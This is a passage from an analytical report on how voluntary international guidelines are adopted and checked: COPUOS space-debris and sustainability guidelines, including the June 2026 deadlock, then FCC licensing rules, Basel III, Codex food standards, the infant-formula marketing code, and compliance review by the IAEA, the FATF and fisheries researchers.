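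European radiation law avoids the problem by letting ministers outvote a reluctant government, which works because the member states had already agreed to this procedure in a treaty. Governments are unlikely to let COPUOS override them in this way. Martinez (2026) reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* that its members remain firmly committed to consensus even as they discuss reforms.

### Emerging states and the fear of barriers to entry

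Concern about barriers to entry continued after COPUOS adopted the guidelines. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, South Africa repeated in the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee in February 2026 that the guidelines should not make space activities harder for developing nations. It thought that help with building expertise could reduce this risk.

There is a good argument for this concern. Martinez himself told Aerospace America in 2018 that established spacefaring nations already accepted many of the practices in the guidelines, while emerging ones accepted them less or not at all. The leading states were therefore asking others to adopt what they already did. A country with its first satellite and no space regulator has to create one before it can supervise anything, and it did little to cause the congestion it now has to help manage.

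The argument also has limits. Martinez points out in his later article that established space nations have old laws and institutions that are slow to change, while newcomers can write current practice into their first space law. Emerging states also lose if congestion makes useful orbits too dangerous or expensive. The negotiators deliberately left states to decide how to implement the guidelines, and COPUOS asked only for implementation "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

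These concessions made agreement easier but the guidelines less clear. Martinez accepts that this flexibility can lead to uncertain or inconsistent implementation. The fear of barriers therefore slowed the working group in its first few years and helped to keep the final text general.

### The deadlock of June 2026

COPUOS met in Vienna from 10 to 18 June 2026 and could not adopt a report on the session. The immediate dispute began in February, when the United States told the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee that it rejected the term "developing countries" and preferred "countries in special situations". China and several other delegations wanted to keep the familiar term. *Is COPUOS at a turning point?*, from the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, describes how the February session ended with a report limited to procedure. Delegations tried several other wordings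 in June, without success.

The final afternoon shows how such disputes use up time. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript, records delegations reviewing the draft report paragraph by paragraph. The Italian chair had tried to shorten the report by leaving out national positions and labelling each passage as procedure, summary or decision. This led to a new argument over where each sentence belonged.

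Delegates disagreed even over the verb "noted". The American delegate called it "a soft action, but it is an action" and wanted another word for passages that summarised the discussion. South Africa's delegate answered that noting something was only an acknowledgement and never a decision. The General Assembly had tried to settle this question in 2001 by declaring the term neutral.

Other disputes had little to do with space safety. Russia wanted the report to mention its consultations on a draft resolution about space technology and peace, but Britain, Canada, Ukraine and the United States objected to various versions of the sentence. Argentina wanted the report to link to national statements, so that readers could see it had distanced itself from the UN's 2030 development agenda. Ukraine proposed a sentence about its position on a training centre hosted by Russia's space corporation, and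 Russia opposed the addition. The British delegate warned that at that pace the delegates would not produce a report.

The session had to end by 7 pm because the UN was short of money. Delegations got a little extra time and continued without interpreters after about 7.15. They finished the sections on procedure and decisions. The chair then offered to write the summary of the debates himself, as the Legal Subcommittee had accepted at its last session. China supported him but wanted the summary to cover the major disputes too. The United States refused to join consensus on the proposed wording. Egypt and South Africa regretted that the text no longer specifically mentioned developing countries, but Egypt still backed the chair's proposal.

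According to Martinez, the committee adopted no report, so it had no agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, either for itself or for its two subcommittees. A second group, on space situational awareness (tracking objects in orbit and predicting close approaches), also failed to agree on its draft recommendations. States also failed to agree on whether to hold a large UN space conference in 2027, although many supported it and Austria had offered to pay a significant part of the cost.

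### Membership and money

Martinez blames the committee's difficulties on tension between the major space powers, the committee's growth and the UN's shortage of cash. COPUOS had 92 members when it adopted the sustainability guidelines in 2019 and 104 in 2025, according to the National Space Society's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025). Six more joined in 2026. Martinez argues that this growth strengthens the committee's legitimacy but slows its decisions, and that delegations now have to weaken texts to reach agreement.

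The attendance figures make growth in membership look less important. The 2019 session was attended by 79 member states according to the committee's report, the 2025 session by 81 according to the National Space Society, and the 2026 session by 84 nations according to Martinez. Attendance rose by only about six per cent while membership rose by almost 20. The governments most involved in the arguments on 18 June, such as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Ukraine and Argentina, were all already members in 2019. The old members were enough to produce a deadlock, though a larger committee probably does need longer to negotiate.

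The shortage of money did more direct damage. Many governments pay their UN contributions late or not at all, and the UN cut the 2026 session from eight days to seven. It limited most statements to three minutes and moved much of the substantive work into informal talks held only in English. Some documents were not available until the last afternoon, which left delegations that work in other languages little time to check the report they were supposed to approve. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*, Switzerland complained during the general debate that shorter sessions and limits on interpretation made the discussions less effective. The United Nations (2025) had already recorded concern about a sharp reduction in working group consultations between sessions in 2025 and 2026.

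But more time might not have saved the report. The American delegate said during the meeting that no amount of discussion would produce agreed language on the Russian resolution. The disagreement over "developing countries" was about political identity and priorities, and it had already lasted four months. The budget cuts did make it harder to find compromises where they were possible, and they gave delegations a reason to stop looking.

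### What governments settled after June

The committee had agreed that Italy, which holds the chair for 2026 and 2027, would lead talks on the 2027 agenda and schedule, aiming to settle both at the General Assembly in October. The committee did reach consensus on a new chair after the June session, confirming Mario Cospito, the head of the Italian Space Agency, according to Adnkronos' *L'Italia confermata alla presidenza del comitato COPUOS delle Nazioni Unite*. He succeeded Teodoro Valente, whom members had chosen in June.

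The Assembly's Fourth Committee, whose subjects include outer space, had taken up the item by early November. UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025) shows that in the previous year the chair of COPUOS submitted the main draft resolution there, while Russia and five other states submitted a separate one on space technology and peace. The 2027 agenda could also be put to the committee in a draft resolution. WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026), a news agency report of 3 November, covers the debate but does not mention an agreement on the agenda. The 2027 agenda may therefore still be unsettled, although the change of chair is settled.

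The 21 sustainability guidelines and the debris guidelines remain in place despite the deadlock, and states can keep applying them without an agreed agenda in Vienna. But the deadlock hinders work that depends on new decisions, such as revising the guidelines or adding details that governments left out the first time.

### Does consensus make up for the delay?

Defenders of the slow route argue that a text everybody has accepted carries more weight. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Aerospace America that the long process made the guidelines stronger because so many countries could raise their concerns. Audrey Schaffer, who helped negotiate them for the United States, called them a universal political agreement. Simonetta di Pippo, then director of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, went further, arguing in a panel discussion reported by SpaceNews that consensus meant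 all member states would adhere to them.

Her prediction is much stronger than the early evidence. Martinez lists written reports on implementation by 2022 from four of the 92 states that had adopted the guidelines (Britain, Belgium, France and Russia) and from the European Space Agency. This count understates what governments were doing, since most of them reported in speeches, and Canada had begun to compare its regulations with the guidelines within days of their adoption. But Martinez warns that a country can take part in the negotiations without its own authorities absorbing the guidelines.

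The Russian report is perhaps the best evidence for the defenders. Russia had delayed adoption to get more guidelines, but it later submitted a paper on how it applied one of the 21. In the same year it submitted another on the "unresolved tasks" of space safety, so it had hardly dropped its other demands. But it was working within a framework it had helped negotiate, which it might not have done with a text written by Western agencies alone.

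Companies had a more practical objection. Matthew Desch, the chief executive of Iridium, which had lost a satellite in the 2009 collision, supported the guidelines and said his company already followed them. But he told Aerospace America that they lacked "teeth" and relied on the goodwill of parties that might have no incentive to comply. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, replied in effect that most states take political commitments seriously and see little difference between voluntary and binding ones.

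The other cases suggest that guidelines can gain wide acceptance without universal consensus. The ICRP's recommendations reached European law because a treaty required common standards, and governments did not have to renegotiate the underlying science among a hundred states. Six large non-member countries backed the OECD principles within about a month. Neither case shows that COPUOS could have done the same, because radiation protection had decades of accepted practice behind it and the OECD principles demanded very little.

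Governments seeking consensus also tend to postpone the difficult details. Under the 2019 guidelines, states should provide contact information for satellite operators and share data on objects in orbit. In 2025 COPUOS created the expert group on situational awareness to work out how to do this, and 96 experts from 40 countries have contributed. By November 2026, more than seven years after governments agreed on the principle, the group was still drafting a recommendation on designated points of contact, including channels for operators to reach each other at any hour.

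## How do endorsed guidelines become national rules?

The General Assembly's 2007 resolution left each state to choose how to apply the debris guidelines. Most spacefaring states chose licensing, so a company must explain how it will avoid creating debris before it can operate a satellite. Banking supervisors negotiate standards and then write them into their own rulebooks. Food standards had been voluntary for decades when a trade treaty attached legal consequences to them. Governments can also adopt only the parts of a text they like, as most have done with the World Health Organization's code on marketing infant formula.

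### Licence conditions for satellites

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise their companies' space activities, and a state may have to pay for damage that a private satellite causes. Governments therefore had a reason to ask operators about debris before the UN guidelines existed.

In the United States, the government's standard practices of 2001, revised in 2019, cover federal agencies' own missions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses commercial satellites because they transmit by radio. According to the FCC's *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022), the agency adopted its first comprehensive debris rules in 2004, using its general power to decide whether a licence serves the public interest. Applicants had to state that they had assessed and limited the risk of explosions and collisions. They also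 had to describe how they would dispose of the satellite and how much fuel they would keep for disposal.

The 2004 rules did not contain the 25-year limit, but the FCC consistently applied it in licensing decisions on satellites below geostationary orbit. Applicants who ignored it risked being refused a licence, so the limit was close to compulsory long before the agency put a time limit in its regulations.

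The FCC updated the rules in 2020, and some companies petitioned it to reconsider. Its reply clarified, among other things, what operators must disclose about a satellite's ability to manoeuvre (Benton Institute, *FCC Adopts Guidance on Orbital Debris Mitigation Rules*). In July 2026 the FCC replaced its whole satellite rulebook (DLA Piper, *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process*, 2026), mainly to speed up licensing. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, celebrated a "golden age of space innovation". The agency still kept its control over debris. An operator can now receive a conditional licence before its disposal plan is final, but Holland & Knight (2026) report that it cannot launch until the FCC has approved the plan.

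This route works only within the licensing agency's authority. Rocket stages fall under the Federal Aviation Administration, which proposed a rule for their disposal in 2023. The agency has since withdrawn the proposal and will set debris conditions case by case, according to *Space Debris Regulations* (2026), a post on SpaceNexus' company blog.

France started with a general law, the Space Operations Act of June 2008, which requires operators to get authorisation from the minister responsible for space. The French space agency, CNES, checks the technical file. The detailed requirements, including the 25-year limit, are in an order of March 2011, so the government could revise them in 2024 without amending the act. CNES had also represented France in the IADC, where it helped to write the guidelines, and it now checks whether private operators follow them.

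French operators get a state guarantee in return. If an authorised operation damages somebody else's property, the operator pays up to roughly 60 million euros and the state covers the rest. Operating without authorisation can lead to a fine of 200,000 euros, which is small compared with the price of most satellites, so the guarantee is probably the stronger reason to comply.

Italy's space agency helped write the IADC guidelines, but Italy had no general law on authorising private space activities until June 2025, so it had no general licence to which it could attach the guidelines for companies. The new law covers anyone operating from Italian territory and Italian operators abroad, and makes the space agency responsible for the technical checks.

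### How ISO 24113 makes the wording testable

The UN guidelines don't define "long-term presence", so a licensing official has nothing to measure. ISO 24113, first published in 2010 and last revised in 2023, turns such phrases into numerical requirements. *A Party for Everyone* (2024), a European Space Policy Institute (ESPI) study supported by the European Space Agency (ESA), lists the standard among the instruments with detailed and often quantifiable provisions.

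| UN guidelines, 2007 | ISO 24113 | Evidence an operator can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the potential for break-ups | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental break-up before the end of life | Failure analysis of tanks, batteries and other energy sources |
| Limit long-term presence in low Earth orbit | Leave the region within 25 years | Calculation of the orbit's lifetime |
| Dispose of the spacecraft, with no success rate | At least a 90 per cent chance that disposal succeeds | Reliability analysis of the systems that disposal needs |

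Even a limit stated in years needs an agreed method of calculation. The upper atmosphere expands when the Sun is active and pulls satellites down sooner, so an operator could appear to meet the limit by assuming a very active Sun. The American standard practices therefore call for conservative projections of solar activity, and a separate standard, ISO 27852, covers how to estimate how long an orbit will last.

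A regulator has to use the engineering analysis before launch to judge whether a satellite's design meets the 90 per cent requirement, because whether one satellite leaves orbit does not show what its chances were. A large fleet can meet the requirement and still leave a lot of debris. If an operator launches 1,000 satellites and each has a 90 per cent chance of successful disposal, about 100 will remain in orbit as uncontrolled objects. ESPI finds that international instruments have moved towards higher disposal success rates and shorter times in orbit.

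ESA has adopted ISO 24113 for its own projects, so a manufacturer that wants an ESA contract must meet the standard even if its national regulator has never asked about debris.

### From 25 years to five

In September 2022 the FCC adopted a much shorter limit than the international one. Satellites that end their missions in or passing through low Earth orbit and will re-enter uncontrolled must now re-enter as soon as practicable, and no more than five years after the mission. *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* stressed that the rule covers both American licensees and foreign-licensed operators that serve the American market.

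The best evidence against the change came from NASA, whose debris office had calculated that cutting the limit from 25 years to five would reduce debris by only 10 per cent over 200 years. The office called this "not a statistically significant benefit". Several satellite companies, including Eutelsat, Lynk and Kepler, argued for keeping the 25-year limit, and most of its supporters cited the NASA study.

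Darren McKnight, a debris specialist, replied that the simulation measured the wrong thing for satellite operators. It counted catalogued debris throughout low Earth orbit after two centuries, so it left out fragments below about 800 km, which fall back within decades but can destroy satellites before then. According to the FCC's order, fragments too small to track account for 97 to 98 per cent of the risk of losing a mission in low Earth orbit. A typical dead satellite would also make 135,000 uncontrolled orbits in 25 years, and operators would have to keep steering around it.

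The FCC found this persuasive. NASA's result could still be correct, because it concerned the amount of debris in the distant future, while the FCC also considered collisions and avoidance manoeuvres over the next few decades. The right number of years depends partly on which of these a regulator is trying to reduce.

Some of the rule's supporters also had little to lose. SpaceX, which argued for faster disposal, flies most of its satellites at around 550 km or lower, where the atmosphere usually removes a dead satellite within about five years. Astroscale, another supporter, develops services for removing debris. The rule mainly burdens operators of small satellites without engines in higher orbits, who must choose a lower orbit or add equipment. The FCC gave academic and research missions some extra flexibility.

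Leading members of the House science committee also questioned whether Congress had given the FCC, a communications regulator, this role. Rosenworcel (2022), then the agency's chair, cited the Communications Act of 1934 and the FCC's 2004 debris order in letters to members of Congress that October. SpaceNews reported that NASA was still leading a review of the 25-year figure in the government's own practices when the FCC acted. The United States therefore had a five-year rule for companies and a 25-year recommendation for its own agencies.

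The FCC gave operators two years to prepare. The FCC's *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024), an August notice, announced that the White House budget office had approved the paperwork. ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. The IADC still accepted up to 25 years in 2026, so the FCC and ESA, which is an IADC member, had set stricter limits than the common guidelines without needing anyone's consent.

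### Basel III: supervisors adopt their own text

The members of the Basel Committee supervise banks in their own countries, so they should have had the easiest path to national rules. The process started quickly. The governors and heads of supervision who oversee the committee agreed on the main numbers of the Basel III accord on 12 September 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul that November, a month before the committee published the full text.

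The accord raised the share of its assets that a bank must fund with shareholders' money, known as common equity. Supervisors weight the assets by risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The minimum rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would once have needed $2 billion of common equity and would now need $7 billion, including the full buffer.

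Members agreed to start applying the accord in January 2013. The European Union began a year late, in January 2014. American regulators finished their rules in July 2013 and also applied them to the largest banks from January 2014.

Adoption of the final part has gone much worse. In December 2017 the committee limited how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own risk models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. The rules were due in January 2022, but the committee postponed them to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the later date.

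| Jurisdiction | Route to national rules | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation adopted in 2024 | Most rules in force since January 2025; rules on trading risk postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Bank regulator's rules, with several changes of date | Most rules due in January 2027; internal models for trading risk due in January 2028 |
| United States | First proposal in July 2023, new proposal in March 2026 | Still a proposal in July, with no start date |

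The first American proposal went beyond the international text. Regulators estimated it would raise common equity requirements by 16 per cent at the banks it covered, which included every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to opposition in Congress, among banks and within the Federal Reserve's own board.

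The regulators issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that it would make the main approach mandatory only for the largest and most international banks. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the package would cut common equity requirements by up to an estimated 4.8 per cent for the largest banks, 5.2 per cent for regional banks and 7.8 per cent for community banks.

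The proposal had no implementation date. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk teams would struggle to get funding to prepare without one. The comment period ended in June, and *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026) still described the package as proposals on 21 July. Mondaq had expected final rules later in the year.

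Delay in the United States led other regulators to delay too. Britain's regulator moved its start date to 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. The European Commission gave a similar reason for postponing the rules on trading risk, because European banks compete with American ones in those markets. Regulators had negotiated the common standard to prevent unfair competition, but concern about it now led them to wait for each other.

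The Basel record suggests that national adoption is not guaranteed even when the drafters are also regulators. These regulators have both the expertise to write the standards and the legal power to apply them at home. But domestic banks and politicians, who had no seat on the Basel Committee, can influence how the standards become national rules.

### How trade law gave weight to food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies created in the early 1960s, writes standards on matters such as additives, labels and pesticide residues. Governments could ignore these standards without legal consequences until 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures took effect. The agreement covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health.

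The agreement names Codex as the source of international food safety standards and requires members to base their measures on those standards where they exist. A national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A country can choose a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment. Codex standards themselves remain voluntary, but under this separate treaty a country that departs from them can face a formal dispute and trade sanctions.

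The dispute over beef hormones shows the effect. The European Community had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones since 1989. Codex rejected proposed limits for hormone residues in 1991 but adopted them in July 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Europe for not basing the ban on an adequate risk assessment. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year.

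The Appellate Body also limited the legal force of Codex. A panel had read "based on" a standard to mean "conforming to" it. The Appellate Body rejected this reading, reasoning that governments had not plainly agreed to make voluntary standards binding. Members could therefore depart from Codex if they had a scientific justification.

This route works mainly against rules that are stricter than the international standard. An exporter has reason to complain about a ban that keeps its beef out, but seldom about a country that lets unsafe food in. Trade law is therefore better at removing national differences that block imports than at making lax governments protect their own consumers. If a similar trade rule applied to satellites, the five-year limit might be more open to legal challenge than a country's lack of any debris rules.

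Legal weight also made Codex harder to run. Delegates in 1995 knew that their vote could decide a trade dispute, and the narrow result reflected that. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Neither standard would have passed under the consensus rule of COPUOS. Voting let Codex act despite deep disagreement, but it also meant that trade law would support standards that nearly half the voting members had opposed.

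### The breast-milk substitutes code: wide but partial uptake

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The United States voted against. The code recommends that governments ban advertising infant formula to the public, giving free samples to mothers and promoting formula in hospitals. WHO could have proposed it as a regulation, which binds every member that does not opt out, but the Assembly chose a recommendation to gain wider support.

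Forty-three years later, most countries had put at least part of the code into law, but few had adopted all of it. According to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024), 146 of WHO's 194 member states had legal measures in March 2024 and 48 had none. Only 33 countries (17 per cent) had laws substantially aligned with the code. Another 40 had moderately aligned laws, and 73 had adopted only some provisions.

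The number of countries with some legal measure implementing the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes has grown slowly. PAHO's *Laws to protect breastfeeding inadequate in most countries* (2016) reported 135, and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020) reported 136. Part of the later increase may be due to better record-keeping. In the Western Pacific, some of the improvement since 2024 came from officials finding older laws, according to WHO Western Pacific (2026). By February 2026, eight countries in the region had laws substantially aligned with the Code, and ten had no legal measure.

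A country can also be rated "substantially aligned", the top group, when important parts are missing from its laws. Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Breastfeeding rates are increasing but improved support is needed* (2025) applies the label to countries whose binding measures include "a significant set of provisions", as measured by a score. Some South Asian laws in this group don't cover formula for older infants and young children, or have weak safeguards against conflicts of interest in the health system.

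A case in the Philippines shows that internationally endorsed guidelines can lack legal force until national legislation adopts them. President Corazon Aquino enacted a national Milk Code in 1986 that followed the WHO text closely. In 2006 the health department issued tougher rules, including a complete advertising ban based on later Assembly resolutions. An industry association sued, and in October 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1981 code bound companies because national legislation had adopted much of it, but that the later resolutions did not bind them because no legislation had adopted those. The court upheld most of the new rules but struck down the advertising ban.

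This matters for any guideline that its drafters keep updating. The World Health Assembly (2025) adopted a resolution on digital marketing, which it recognised as the dominant form of marketing in many countries. A law that copied the 1981 wording may not cover an influencer's paid post, so whether the new resolution changes anything for companies depends on how each country wrote its law. France can make such updates more easily because it separates a general act from a technical order.

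Manufacturers have resisted throughout. The code asks governments to restrict how an industry sells its product, so a company gains directly from each provision a legislature leaves out. WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024), the source of the 2024 count, covers monitoring and enforcement as well as the text of laws. Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024) highlights that report's examples of companies interfering with national efforts.

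Fuller adoption is associated with more breastfeeding. Countries with substantially aligned laws report that an average of 54 per cent of infants are exclusively breastfed, compared with 24 per cent in countries with no legal measures, according to *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), a page from PMNCH, a maternal and child health partnership. WHO's latest status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), also finds an association. The 30-point gap cannot be attributed to the laws alone, since a government that passes a strict law may also pay for counselling and maternity leave, and a country where breastfeeding is already normal may find the law easier to pass.

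### What predicts uptake

Countries adopt guidelines much faster when a regulator already has licensing authority. The FCC could require debris plans in 2004 without a new law from Congress, whereas Italy had to legislate first. But regulators don't always use the authority they have. American bank regulators have had all the power they need since 2017, and they still had no final rules in July 2026.

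Cost explains more of that difference. The five-year rule cost little for operators that already flew their satellites low, including the largest operator. The 2023 bank proposal would have been costly for almost every large bank at once. Both went beyond the international text, so strictness alone does not seem to explain why the outcomes differed. A regulator's chances of getting a stricter rule adopted depend on how many powerful companies would have to change what they do.

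Domestic industry can support or oppose making a guideline a national rule. SpaceX wanted other companies to clear their satellites from crowded orbits, and Astroscale stood to gain customers from debris rules. Formula manufacturers have no comparable reason to support limits on their own advertising. Companies are more likely to support guidelines that protect them from each other than guidelines that protect the public from their products, which usually need a determined health ministry or an active campaign to become national rules.

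A country with a large market can extend its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there. The FCC's limit applies to foreign satellite operators that want American customers, and the Space Act that the European Commission proposed in June 2025 would similarly cover foreign companies that serve the EU. But this influence favours whichever rules the large market has. In banking, America's rivals had a reason to wait when the US government hesitated, because of the size of the American market.

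These patterns come from a few well-documented cases, and the factors overlap, so nobody can say how much each contributes. A prior treaty can override most of these factors, as it did for the Euratom directive on radiation.

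## How is compliance assessed when nothing is binding?

The World Health Organization counts the countries that have laws on infant formula, but this count doesn't show whether companies obey them. No court or inspector is automatically responsible for checking compliance with a voluntary text. Instead, states report on themselves, experts from other countries review them, outside researchers score them, or monitoring instruments record what they do.

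### States reporting on themselves

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them in gamma radiography. A lost or stolen source can injure people, so the IAEA has a code of conduct for the three most dangerous of its five categories of source. According to the IAEA's web page *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, the agency strengthened the code after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the new text in September 2003, and its General Conference welcomed the approval while recognising that the code was not legally binding.

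The General Conference urged each state to write to the agency's Director General, expressing support and confirming that it was working towards following the code. By the IAEA's count, 153 states have written. Its public list, updated in August 2025, also records which states have named a contact point for imports and exports and which have made available their answers to a questionnaire on this trade. A state with hardly any regulation can truthfully write that it is working towards following the code, so the letters are evidence of political support but not much evidence of compliance.

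The agency gets more detail from a reporting process it set up in 2006. States meet every three years to review progress and share experience, according to *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, a page from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA. They also submit national reports, some of which the agency released with the conference proceedings *Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*. Each government assesses its own compliance, and the evidence is limited to what its officials know and choose to include.

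Governments do sometimes admit weaknesses. In June 2025, experts from 112 countries discussed the guidance on disused sources, which supplements the code and to which 75 states have committed. The IAEA's *Management of Disused Radioactive Sources* reports that a global survey found large differences between regions. Many countries struggled with national policy, deciding when a disused source becomes waste, and setting up a disposal programme. An IAEA director said discussions at the meeting had validated the results, but most of the participants presumably worked for the governments concerned.

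This candour probably depends on the low stakes, since a government that reports a gap may get advice but faces no penalty. Omissions are harder to deal with. If a state submits nothing, others can't tell whether it complies, and even an honest regulator can't report sources it has lost track of.

Self-reports can also hide differences between countries. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) sends its members a questionnaire about its voluntary 1995 Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries. In the 2011 round, the European Union answered most questions on behalf of all its member countries. Most of the European statistics in FAO (2012) therefore come from only four respondents, the EU and three countries outside it, and can't show whether one EU country manages its fisheries better than another.

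### Peer review of money laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, has the best-known system of peer review. It publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, as FATF members or through regional bodies that use the same method.

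A small team of legal, financial and law enforcement experts from other countries carries out each evaluation, with help from FATF staff. The country being evaluated first sends its laws, regulations, statistics and case examples. The team then visits for about two weeks to interview officials, banks and other businesses. It drafts a report, the country comments on it, and the full membership discusses and adopts the final version.

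Since 2013 the method has included two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, the team checks whether a country has the laws and institutions that each recommendation calls for, and rates it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, it examines 11 outcomes and rates each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A law requiring banks to report suspicious transactions, for example, helps a country's technical rating, but a good effectiveness rating also requires banks to send useful reports and investigators to act on them.

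The FATF uses "effectiveness" in a sense close to Raustiala's, looking for results and not just legislation. But nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors can't measure how much of it a country stops. Instead, they judge from convictions, confiscated assets and the quality of supervision, taking the country's risks into account.

The two sets of ratings have diverged considerably. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations in law, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively. Someone who saw only the technical ratings would have thought the problem was mostly under control.

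Poor ratings can put a country on a public list. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country entered the FATF's review pool if, for example, it was partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 recommendations, or had low effectiveness on at least six of the 11 outcomes. It then normally had a year to improve. If serious problems remained, the FATF could agree an action plan with the government and add the country to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. A separate black list covers the most serious cases, for which the FATF calls on other countries to take precautions or countermeasures. A country can leave the grey list once it has completed its action plan and a visiting team has confirmed that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

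These consequences give peer review more weight than a self-report, but they also give governments a reason to prepare for the visit and argue over the ratings. The assessed country supplies much of the evidence and knows the dates well in advance. The members who adopt the report will be evaluated themselves, which could make them lenient or make them insist that everyone meet the same standard.

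Numerical triggers can also miss a serious weakness. The FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States found it non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership and rated its effectiveness on the corresponding outcome as low. This gap mattered because anonymous companies are a common way to hide criminal money. But the United States did well on most other outcomes and stayed out of the review pool.

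### Peer review of bank rules

The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' rules under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme since 2012. Supervisors from other jurisdictions compare national regulations with the Basel standards clause by clause. They ask the national authorities about differences and use bank data to estimate how much each one affects reported capital. Parts of the rules, and the rules as a whole, each receive one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant.

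The grades can embarrass even powerful members. In December 2014 the committee rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, while it rated the American rules "largely compliant". A main problem was that the EU had exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge that the Basel standard requires. The committee could not make the EU remove the exemption.

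Several authorities amended their regulations during their reviews, and the assessors took the changes into account, so a good final grade doesn't necessarily mean that a country's rules were good when the review started. These amendments are a useful result of peer review, but counting them makes the grades a less reliable record of how members behave when they aren't under review.

The clause-by-clause reviews also cover only what the rules require, not how banks apply them. The committee studied that separately, and in 2013 it published an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same hypothetical loans. For some outliers, differences in their models could move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent by as much as two percentage points in either direction. Two banks with similar assets could therefore follow the same compliant rules and report quite different capital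 ratios.

### Outside researchers and the fisheries code

*Safe Conduct?* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues, 2008) independently evaluated compliance with the FAO fisheries code in the 53 countries that each landed more than 150,000 tonnes of marine fish a year and together accounted for over 95 per cent of the reported world catch. *Nature* published the work in early 2009. The researchers objected that the FAO let countries assess their own compliance subjectively and without a common structure. They also found that some governments filed long reports on research, trade or fish farming, which could distract from failures in managing their fisheries.

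The researchers focused on Article 7 of the code, which covers fisheries management, and turned its 46 clauses into 44 questions. They scored each country from zero to ten on each question. Twenty-five questions covered what they called intentions, such as management objectives and precautionary planning. The other 19 covered implementation, including control of fleets and fishing gear, social and economic factors, and surveillance.

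The team drew its evidence from laws, publications, websites and contacts in each country, mostly for 2003 to 2005. The country reports ran to about 1,200 pages with 2,500 references. The team cross-checked its scores, had outside experts validate most of them, and published the reports so anyone could suggest corrections. It also recorded how uncertain it was about each score, and combined the scores with a statistical method that carried this uncertainty into the final result.

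One question, for instance, was about reference points, the benchmarks managers use to judge whether a fish stock is in good condition. A country that had made only a basic estimate for one or two fisheries would normally score no more than three out of ten. A country that had done the same for most of its fisheries could score up to six, and the top scores required up-to-date methods for most stocks. Published guidance like this makes the scores easier to challenge, though researchers still have to decide what counts as "most" or "up-to-date".

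No country reached 70 per cent, the study's threshold for a good score. Only six (Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia) came within the margin of error of 60 per cent, and 28 scored below 40 per cent, which counted as a fail. Over 90 per cent of the countries were failing to deal with excess fishing capacity. Common Dreams (2009), a news site, reported that the 28 failing countries took more than 40 per cent of the world's marine catch.

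Implementation scores averaged 8 per cent lower than intention scores. Nineteen countries failed on intentions and 28 on implementation. The gap was wider on some subjects. Nine countries, including China, India, Brazil and Russia, scored at least 20 per cent lower for using target reference points than for estimating them. They had some of the science but were not using it to the same extent to manage their fisheries.

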